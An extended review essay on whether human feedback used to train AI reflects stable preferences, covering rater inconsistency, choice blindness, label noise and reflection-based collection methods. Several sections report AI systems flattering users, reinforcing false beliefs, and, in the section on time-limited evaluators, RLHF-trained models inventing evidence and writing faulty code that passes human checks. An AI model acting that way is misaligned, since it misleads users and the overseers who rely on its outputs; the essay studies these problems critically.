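Reflection is most likely to make judgments worse when people can feel the quality of something but can't easily describe it, and have to give reasons before they choose. For example, a rater might be comparing two replies to someone whose dog has just died. One sounds as if a friend wrote it. The other is well organized and includes three suggestions for coping with grief. If the rater has to write a justification first, the second reply may win because its suggestions are easier to mention than the first reply's friendly tone. A grief counsellor could check whether the suggestions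 are sound, but would have less authority on which reply is more comforting. To judge that, it would make more sense to ask people who had recently lost a pet which reply they would rather have received, and to let them choose before asking them to explain.

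## Do the ratings used to train AI reflect stable preferences?

Developers rarely ask one person to judge the same answer twice, so most AI feedback datasets can't show whether a rater would give the same label again. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched for accidental repeats in two datasets where each person had rated many items.

In PRISM, which dates from late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. In the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 requests to a chatbot on a scale of harmfulness from 0 to 100.

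Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether the same person gave similar scores when rating two very similar prompts. They used a small language model to measure how close the prompts were in meaning, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help running a nuclear reactor without its safety systems, and 0 to another that used different technical terms.

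They conclude that much of RLHF "models noise as signal". The examples are striking, but the percentages need a closer look.

### Were the repeats really repeats?

The search matched only the prompts. Up to four chatbots replied to each opening prompt in PRISM, so a person could reasonably give very different scores to two answers to the same prompt. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers.

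This problem is probably worse in Ghafouri and colleagues' appendix, where the same similarity cut-off produces 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers to the opening prompts of 7,978 PRISM conversations. Those conversations alone contain at least 40,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt, and scores within a typical conversation spanned 52 points. So most pairs in the larger set probably show a rater preferring one answer to another for the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater scored more than half of their similar pairs inconsistently, a figure that seems to come from the larger set.

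When they required the same prompt, the same answer and the same chatbot, 44 inconsistent pairs remained. They classified these by hand:

- 25 as non-attitudes, including the scores for the greeting
- 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model
- 4 as measurement errors, such as a high score for a chatbot that had only repeated the user's words
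- 1 as a real preference that the person hadn't settled

The classification depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They called all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and the like non-attitudes, which follows almost automatically from that rule. They also selected the 44 pairs because the scores differed, so these pairs can't show how often scores differ on a retest. To measure that, we would also need to know how many exact repeats received similar scores.

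Some of the 44 may not come from separate occasions. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X* that after the opening turn, PRISM showed people two answers from the same chatbot at once. When someone has only written "thank you", the two answers could easily be identical, and a rater might mark one down just to separate them. Scores may also depend on the other answers on the screen, since a greeting can look worse beside a friendlier one. Inconsistent scores matter less for training if the reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, because a rater who scores everything 40 points higher one day doesn't change those comparisons.

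The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, which up to 100 people rated. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so similar requests were often meant to deserve different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the requests in four of the seven pairs did deserve different scores. Their breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, people gave the higher score to the request that the researchers considered more harmful.

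The other three pairs are better evidence, because the researchers judged the two requests in each to be equivalent:

| Subject of both requests | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Looking for weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Running a reactor without its safety systems | 24% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

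The gross change for the app requests was large, but the net change was tiny because people moved in both directions. The average for the reactor requests moved by 15 points. This could be a framing effect, but people may also have seen a real difference between the requests. The one with the higher average mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned maximizing power output, which sounds more like an ordinary aim.

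### Are consistent raters just stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters moves average harm scores by 13.2 points and reverses 18.6% of majority verdicts. They measured inconsistency differently for this result. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation expected in the same number of that person's scores drawn at random.

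The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

The 18.6% also looks too high. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%, and panels of less consistent raters reversed it on 11 requests. Adding the two counts gives 28 out of 150, or 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from. Some of these reversals would probably happen with any smaller pool, because panels of five often disagree about borderline requests. A comparison with panels drawn from random halves of the raters would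 show how many.

Raters may also look consistent because their scores are close to the top of the scale. Imagine 11 requests with true harm levels of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, where the five worst belong to one theme. A lenient rater reports these levels exactly. A strict rater adds 30 to each but can't go above 100, so the five worst receive 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The variance within the theme is 200 for the lenient rater and 16 for the strict one. Dividing by each rater's overall variance corrects for part of this difference, but the ratios are still 0.20 and 0.03. The strict rater therefore looks far more consistent, even though neither rater made any random errors.

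The bottom of the scale can have the opposite effect, making lenient raters look consistent on mild themes. But the ceiling could explain at least part of the strong link between consistency and strictness (a correlation of −0.65). A person can also have a high ratio because they draw careful distinctions. If someone gives a low score to a question about buying a gun legally and a high score to a request for help smuggling guns, their scores on firearms will vary widely. Discarding raters based on this measure would therefore be risky.

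### Do raters notice when someone swaps their choice?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness in AI feedback. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, they saw a new page with one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

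People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, they praised it for being specific and accurate.

The café rater might have a good reason for choosing B and still believe a heading that says they picked A, so missed swaps don't show that 91% of the original choices had no basis. To choose well, a rater has to understand two answers while both are on the screen. To notice a swap, they also have to remember which text they picked and trust that memory over the heading on the page.

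The justifications support this explanation. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), people didn't report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. In 42 cases (21%), their reasons fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 they were too vague to tell. So among unreported swaps where the reasons could be matched to an answer, 62% of the justifications fitted the original choice. Language models sorted the justifications, and Wu checked the results. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed and said nothing.

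A retest with the same pairs would help show whether the choices had a basis, and Wu suggests one as future work. The experiment is more worrying for systems that ask raters to explain or review their labels after the answers have disappeared, because raters may not notice an accidental click.

### How much harm do wrong labels do?

Wu also trained reward models after deliberately reversing some of the labels in Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 training pairs. Accuracy on separate test pairs fell only slightly. In the smaller of two models, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels and by 4.5 points at 30%. But the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. In the smaller model, the gap halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed, and in the larger one, when about 33% were.

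The Bradley-Terry formula explains how both can happen. If a share p of raters prefers A and a random share s of the labels is then reversed, the share of labels for A becomes

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If 90% of raters prefer A, the reward gap is 2.20. Reversing 10% of the labels lowers A's share to 82% and the gap to 1.52. Reversing 30% lowers them to 66% and 0.66. A still scores higher in both cases, so a test that only checks which answer wins would not detect the change. The gap reaches zero when half the labels are reversed.

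In another test, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 chatbot answers. Reversing half the training labels made them no better than coin flips, so the model trained on them picked answers no better than random ones, according to the model trained on the original labels. But the scores this model gave its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought that selection was working. It also tended to score longer answers higher.

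Errors on close calls did the most damage. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, almost no useful signal remained, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact. People also wavered most on close calls in the kidney-allocation experiments. But Wu reversed every label on the close pairs, and a rater choosing at random would get only about half of them wrong, so Wu's experiment probably exaggerates the damage from ordinary wavering.

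### Do ratings and rankings agree?

Preference reversals, like those between choosing and pricing bets, also occur in AI feedback. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores people gave to single answers with side-by-side rankings of the same answers. In one case where the scores and rankings conflicted, the people who ranked the answers chose the denser one and found the other dull. People who ranked answers also wrote more about the differences between them. But the scores and rankings didn't necessarily come from the same people, so some of the conflicts could be ordinary disagreement.

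To compare rankings with scores from the same people, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants in September 2025. The participants talked to four chatbots side by side in each of four sessions. After each session, they ranked the chatbots, scored them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for each. In 68.8% of sessions, the chatbot a participant scored highest was also the one they ranked first, compared with 25% expected by chance. The average rank correlation implies that, leaving ties aside, a participant's scores and rankings put about 79% of pairs in the same order and the other 21% in opposite orders, even though the participant gave both in a single sitting.

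These reversals largely cancelled out across the group, so rankings, scores and prices all put the four chatbots in the same overall order. Developers would have got the same answer from any of the three methods about which chatbot most people prefer, but developers trying to personalize a chatbot would often have picked a different favourite for the same user depending on the method. We can't tell how many of the reversals came from the change of format, because nobody ranked the same conversations twice.

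### Do people reward what they say they want?

The returning participants also reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. Ninety-two percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though most of them now used AI much more often. This is encouraging, but the choice-blindness experiments found that people easily accept a statement they are told is their own. When Kirk and colleagues let them edit their statements, 47% did, mostly making small changes.

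Chen and colleagues checked whether such priorities predict ratings. Before the original conversations, 1,396 of the PRISM participants had said how much they cared about seven qualities, including factual accuracy, creativity and safety. Chen and colleagues built a simple text measure of each quality, such as counting numbers and capitalized words for factual content and cautious phrases for safety. People who cared more about a quality did not, on average, give noticeably higher scores to answers that did better on the matching measure.

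The result changed when the researchers measured chatbots' qualities by how other participants perceived them. People who cared about creativity, for example, tended to give higher scores to chatbots that others had found creative. This effect disappeared when priorities were matched with the wrong qualities, so it wasn't just that everyone liked the best chatbots. The stated priorities therefore seem to mean something, and much of the earlier failure probably came from crude measures, such as counting capitalized words to judge whether an answer was factual.

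But Chen and colleagues found that the strongest influence on scores was length, which the survey hadn't asked about. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average. Some people clearly did have views about length, since those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The researchers also found signs of lasting differences in how much people rewarded length, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to measure one person's taste reliably. Predictions of which answer someone would score higher improved by at most 0.13 percentage points with personal information, and by 1.11 points with a better general model.

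People can also be wrong about why they prefer something. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft. Across 750 choices, people mostly wanted help with emails that took more effort to write (a correlation of 0.60), and urgency made no overall difference. Yet when they later ranked four possible reasons for their choices, urgency came first.

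Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, but the average ranks were nearly tied, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. Urgency may also have had opposing effects that cancelled out. People seemed to want help with urgent emails more when the emails were routine than when they were new, although this pattern wasn't statistically significant. A rule based on people's stated reasons predicted 57.7% of their choices, compared with 61.3% for a rule based on the choices themselves. This gap is real but modest, and it doesn't show that the choices were unstable, since someone can consistently want help with difficult emails and wrongly believe that deadlines are the reason.

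### When does averaging fix the problem?

Defenders of preference data can reply that individual labels don't need to be reliable. People should recognize when one answer is clearly better, and averaging should remove random mistakes.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when the difference in quality is clear. They also found that most PluriHarms raters' scores varied less within a theme than random draws would, so the raters were following some pattern. In *Peering Through Preferences*, ratings and rankings agreed on a short, straightforward question where one answer was correct and the other wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated chatbot answers, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.97, though agreement between people doesn't show that any of them would give the same answer again. *Revisiting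 LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tested judgments of similarity rather than preference. When people judged the same two answers again after a long delay, with the order reversed, their scores never moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Random scores would land that close only about half the time.

Agreement on which of two answers is better tends to be lower. *TaP* (2025) puts it at nearly 80% in its own data, compared with 60–75% elsewhere, and Wu cites 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. To see what averaging can do at 63%, suppose that each rater independently has the same chance, q, of choosing the answer that people would prefer on reflection. Two raters then agree with probability

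q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this to 0.63 gives q ≈ 0.75. A majority of five such raters would choose the better answer about 90% of the time, and a majority of 25 more than 99% of the time. The defence works if mistakes are independent and each rater is right more often than wrong.

But the equation has another solution, q ≈ 0.25. Here, raters agree just as often because most make the same mistake. A majority of five would choose the better answer only about 10% of the time, and adding raters would make the result worse. A developer can't tell from the rate of agreement which situation they are in.

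Suppose each score is the sum of the person's reflective score, a shift b that the wording or presentation causes in everyone, and a random error. If the random errors have a standard deviation of 30 points, averaging five raters reduces this to about 13 and averaging 100 reduces it to 3, but neither changes b. Averaging removed the large individual differences on the app requests, but the 15-point gap on the reactor requests remained after about 90 people had rated both. If that gap is a framing effect, adding more raters would measure it more precisely but not remove it.

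Developers often collect just one label per pair and rely on the reward model to average over many prompts. This works for careless clicks, which follow no pattern the model can learn, but not for an influence that recurs across prompts, such as length. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, every extra 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of people choosing it. Some longer answers may have deserved to win because they contained more useful information, while others may only have looked more thorough to people who hadn't checked the details. Collecting more quick labels would teach a reward model to favour both.

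## Do people judge AI answers differently after reflecting or seeing the consequences?

Averaging ratings can't remove a bias that most raters share. One way to check labels for bias is to ask the same people about the same answer later and see whether they still approve of it.

People could change their verdict on an answer after more thought, more information or experience of the outcome. The café rater might think for longer and notice that answer A never mentions money. An accountant might tell them how often new cafés fail. Or the person who asked for advice might open the café and run out of rent money in the fifth month. These causes are easy to confuse because someone who looks back on an answer after a week has usually had some of each.

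### Flattery that people rate highly

Chatbots often flatter people or agree with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments on how this affects people who want advice about a conflict. Their 2026 version, published in *Science* under the same title, added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

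In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who received affirmation felt 1.04 points more in the right than those who received disapproval and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher.

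A lead of 0.46 points is large enough to affect training. The margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normal, a random user of the affirming chatbot would give a higher score than a random user of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. Comparisons that split 59 to 41 would produce a reward gap of about 0.37, close to the 0.41 in the café example.

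In the other two experiments, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They also gave higher ratings to the answer that affirmed them. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

So people can approve of advice that makes them less likely to put things right. We don't know whether they would have withdrawn their approval on reflection, because the researchers didn't ask them again. In the live experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people may have deserved the affirmation. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as agreement.

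Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed some people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their five studies had 3,075 participants in total, and one lasted three weeks. By the end, users of a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Three weeks of use evidently hadn't discouraged them from seeking its advice. People may find this kind of harm hard to trace, because a dull evening with friends is less obviously connected to a chatbot than a failed café would be.

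### Approval and regret in real conversations

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how this kind of approval can get into training. OpenAI explains that it combines many reward signals and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, but it doesn't say how much weight the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had. Even a minority share can be decisive. Suppose the main signal scores answer B one point above answer A, while the thumbs signal scores A two points above B. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight, A's lead is

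2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

so A wins as soon as the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

In the Anthropic-led study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of both approval and regret in real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They used a Claude model to flag conversations in which the chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions, such as what to write to an ex-partner. In 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand, but moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more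 than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard for a scale with only four levels.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. They did so much less often than average when the conversation showed signs that they had actually acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted. Summaries of these conversations include phrases like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me".

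The method explains part of this drop, though it may also reflect people withdrawing their approval once they see the consequences. The classifier often used expressions of regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values, and people who are complaining are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The researchers didn't compare earlier and later ratings by the same person, and they couldn't see regret that users never typed into the chat.

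Some people don't reconsider even after things go wrong. Users who had adopted false beliefs, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, with the chatbot's encouragement gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Some of the people with such beliefs had lost money or damaged relationships, yet most still held them. These users might give the same approval if asked again a month later.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favours these behaviours as users do. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit the behaviours from a chatbot, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard Anthropic reward model to pick the best. This selection did not change the share of risky answers much. The reward model's training data seems to have made it favour such answers less than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but didn't train it to select against them.

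### Learning whether the advice was right

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had the same people rate the same conversation before and after they learned how things had turned out. Their 200 online participants went shopping for imaginary products:

1. Participants received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about three products whose features they couldn't see.
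2. They bought one of the products or nothing, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.
3. Buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, although people who had bought nothing had no new information.
4. Buyers decided whether to keep the product or return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

Half the participants used a chatbot that Liang and colleagues had trained on immediate feedback, and the rest used one trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes.

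| Chatbot's training | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have thought the two chatbots were about equally good. In the second ratings, one chatbot's average fell by 1.09 points while the other's hardly changed, so asking people twice doesn't by itself explain the fall.

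Liang and colleagues trace the problem to how people predict outcomes. Someone who rates a chatbot immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Suppose a television is worth 1 to the buyer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. If the chance that it does is p, its expected value is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If the true chance is 20%, the expected value is −0.6. A chatbot that convinces the buyer that the chance is 90% raises the buyer's estimate of that value to 0.8, though the television is the same. Training on immediate ratings rewards the chatbot for doing this.

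In the alternative method, a language model simulates what the user would buy and what would happen next, and the judge rates the chatbot after seeing the result. Exaggerating no longer helps the chatbot, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on its claims. If the simulation is wrong about the world, the chatbot could still learn to give bad advice. Another language model also played the judge during training, so people rated the chatbot only in the final test.

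The participants in that test got new information, but no extra time to think and no experience of living with the wrong television. The test also had a right answer, because the researchers had told participants what they needed. Researchers would find it harder to tell a café rater, ten minutes later, whether the asker had needed encouragement.

### Evaluators with a time limit

When people can check an answer themselves, more time might partly make up for not knowing the outcome. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which people with only a few minutes made many mistakes. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to decide whether a model's answer about a long passage was correct, and 10 students ten minutes to judge a computer program. Both groups saw answers from each model before and after RLHF, without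 knowing which was which.

After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of their reading answers, depending on the reward model, and 14 points more of their programs. The share that was correct barely rose. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 points for reading and 18 for programming. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run.

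Evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers from the model trained with one of the reward models, which is worse than random guessing. If each evaluator made independent errors at this rate on every question, a majority vote of five evaluators would be right only about 34% of the time.

Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so we can't tell from their experiment how much a longer one would have helped. People who read the passages without a limit had supplied the correct answers, which suggests that unhurried readers can work them out. But the reward model behind the 58.5% figure was also trained on judgments people made without a time limit, so giving raters more time during training didn't prevent the language model from misleading hurried evaluators later.

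The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. Later research has found a similar gap outside reading and programming. In Liang and colleagues' shopping simulations, training a chatbot on immediate feedback raised satisfaction while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. But Sharma and colleagues tested a more recent reward model and found no strong push toward answers that might harm users, so RLHF doesn't always widen the gap.

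How raters use their time may matter too. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of AI answers. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the answers at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. This doesn't show that rereading improves judgment, because difficult pairs could cause both the back-and-forth and the disagreement, and raters who agree can all be wrong.

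### Has anyone tested a few minutes of reflection?

In a direct test, people would rate AI answers, some of them would reflect for a few minutes, and then everyone would rate the same answers again. No published experiment seems to have done this with a control group.

One small study comes close to testing this in some respects. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had eight people install a browser extension for two weeks. It asked them to rate their chatbot conversations soon after having them. When they later opened an email that seemed related to one of these conversations, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked them to reconsider their ratings. They rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average.

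Participants lowered their trust ratings 32 times and raised them 8 times, and they lowered their accuracy ratings 20 times and raised them 3 times. One participant changed a rating after confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learning that the policy had been repealed. Another raised an answer's accuracy rating after discussing a school project with a chatbot and then consulting several papers.

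These results are tentative. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not have been significant after correcting for the five qualities tested. All the ratings came from eight people, and most of the conversations were about homework. The questions may also have made people more critical. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them notice how often the chatbot agreed with them.

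The closest studies each lack part of the direct test:

| Study | What happened between ratings | Time between ratings | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | No prompt to reflect | Three days | A group that reflected |
| Liang and colleagues | Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement | Same session | A group that only reflected, and one that simply rated again |
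| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | Everyday life, then a reminder of the conversation | 44 hours on average | A group that simply rated again |

We therefore have no direct estimate of how many people would change their judgment of an AI answer after five more minutes of reflection, or in which direction. An experiment to measure this wouldn't be very expensive. Two groups of about 490 people, as in the earlier calculation, would be enough to detect a modest effect. At $10 a label, two labels from each person would cost about $20,000, plus pay for the time spent reflecting.

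### What raters believe about the AI

Raters may also judge the same answer differently depending on who they think wrote it. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that an answer came from another person and others that it came from an AI. People rated the answer 0.64 points higher when they thought a human had written it. But affirmation affected how right people felt they were about equally in both groups.

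People's beliefs about what an AI can do may also affect how they judge it. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group a video of a self-driving car that obeyed traffic laws and overtook safely. A second group saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car saved time and the other left more room for error.

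People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would prefer caution more strongly about two-thirds of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video. The analysis left out nearly half of the 259 recruits, mostly after quality checks, and used only answers given with extreme confidence.

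Changing these beliefs helps only if the new ones are more accurate. A route along a cliff edge, for example, is a good choice only for a car that never swerves. When Dandekar and colleagues simulated this problem, labels based on correct beliefs about the agent's errors gave the best results in three of four cases. The café rater might prefer A because they expect the chatbot to bring up money in its next message. That is a good reason only if the chatbot would really do so.

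People don't always know what has influenced their rating. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examined votes on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. When the site replayed the same text rapidly instead of streaming a fresh answer, the share of decisive wins fell by roughly half. Voters still said they chose based on the substance of the answers. Asking them to think harder about the substance might not help, because they already believed they were judging it.

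### When the first reaction is better evidence

People who know how things turned out can judge advice unfairly. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff found that people thought an event had been more predictable if they knew its outcome. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate. The students rated the same decision higher when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the surgeon had known the same facts in both cases.

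Luck also makes single outcomes unreliable. Suppose 60% of cafés succeed after good advice and 40% succeed after bad advice. If we compare one café of each kind, the one with good advice does better in 36% of cases, does worse in 16%, and ties in 48%. If we drop the ties, about 31% of the remaining labels favour the bad advice. A developer could still identify the better advice by averaging over many cafés, because the labels favour it by 36 to 16 (a reward gap of 0.81), but this would take several years.

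When people rate how much they enjoyed something, waiting may only add errors of memory. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1996 that patients' later ratings of a painful medical procedure depended mostly on its worst and final moments, and hardly at all on how long it had lasted. Someone who looks back on an hour of conversation with a chatbot may likewise remember one clumsy reply and forget fifty minutes they enjoyed. The best time to ask someone whether a joke was funny is probably just after they hear it.

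Approval is harder to interpret when a chatbot comforts people. In Ibrahim and colleagues' research, most people who could choose between chatbot styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better. That feeling is a real benefit, and they are well placed to report it, but their approval is poor evidence that they should follow the chatbot's advice about their marriage. A single thumbs-up doesn't show whether someone liked the comfort or the advice.

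A quick reaction can also catch a problem that formal tests miss. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because its other tests looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers knew no more about the consequences than the users who liked the update, but they were experienced model designers who knew how the chatbot was supposed to behave.

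## Can reflection be built into the collection of feedback, and does it help?

Several research teams have built reflection into the way they collect feedback, although nobody has run the direct test. Their methods take each person from 15 minutes to three weekends.

### Talking to an AI before rating

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a language model to help people work out what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. The 21 participants in their first study watched clips of a simple computer game in which four characters each own an orchard. The blue one earns points by picking apples, sometimes from its neighbours' trees.

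1. The participant watched a few contrasting clips and explained why the blue character's behaviour was or wasn't respectful.
2. The language model guessed which features the participant was relying on, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider.
3. The participant said whether those features mattered, and could go back and revise their earlier comments.
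4. The system found the clip it was least sure how to classify and asked the participant about it.

A language model then used the whole conversation, which took 16 minutes on average, to predict how the participant would judge new clips. Afterwards, participants labelled 50 clips to test the predictions. Accuracy was 68%, compared with 59% for a similar system that collected examples with explanations but held no reflective conversation. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in imaginary accidents, and accuracy was 65% with the reflective conversation and 53% without it.

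These gains don't show that anyone's preferences improved. Participants labelled the clips only after the conversation, so there are no earlier labels to compare them with. The reflective system also had more information about each person. If its suggestions changed someone's idea of respect, that person's labels would change to match, and the transcript would help predict those labels whether the new idea was better or worse.

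In the driving study, quick labels worked better than conversation. A simple model trained on 30 of a person's labels was right 79% of the time. At the participants' pace, 30 labels took about seven minutes, while the conversation took 18. In the orchard study, a model trained on 30 labels was right only 59% of the time, perhaps because respect could depend on a sequence of actions, which a simple model couldn't learn from so few examples. But participants gave all these labels after the conversation, which may have made the labels more consistent.

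### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collected values instead of ratings. Their 500 American participants took a median of 15 minutes. Each picked one of three difficult messages to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and told an AI interviewer what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan like "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asked about their own past choices and what they had paid attention to when making them. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to look for when replying. One card included whether the chatbot could help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to.

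Participants then read three AI-written stories, each about someone who moves from one card's value to another's, and said whether that person had become wiser. When most people said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network, called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If some people think A is wiser than B, and others think C is wiser than A, C benefits from both judgments.

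Participants liked the process, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly. Among women who had considered an abortion or had one, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

The stories are a weak point because Klingefjord and colleagues designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they admit they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Telling half the participants each story in reverse would test this. If most people in both groups thought the character had become wiser, the arrow would show only that the AI writes persuasive stories.

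The three researchers had not yet tested a chatbot trained on the graph. They later helped extend the approach to institutions in a proposal called full-stack alignment. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider that proposal largely descriptive because it doesn't explain how to train a system.

### Letting raters compare notes

Raters can also discuss their labels with each other and then label again. Five graduate students labeled data for *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), which divides French citizens' contributions to a public consultation into separate arguments. Four of them met to discuss difficult cases a third of the way through about 12 hours of paid work. Their average score on a measure of disagreement fell from 0.10 to 0.08.

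Practice alone might explain this small change. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) found that people who repeatedly labelled examples of social influence became faster and more confident. Simply looking again may also increase agreement. In one task in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a majority of people agreed on 92.4% of items at first and 96.6% after revising their answers.

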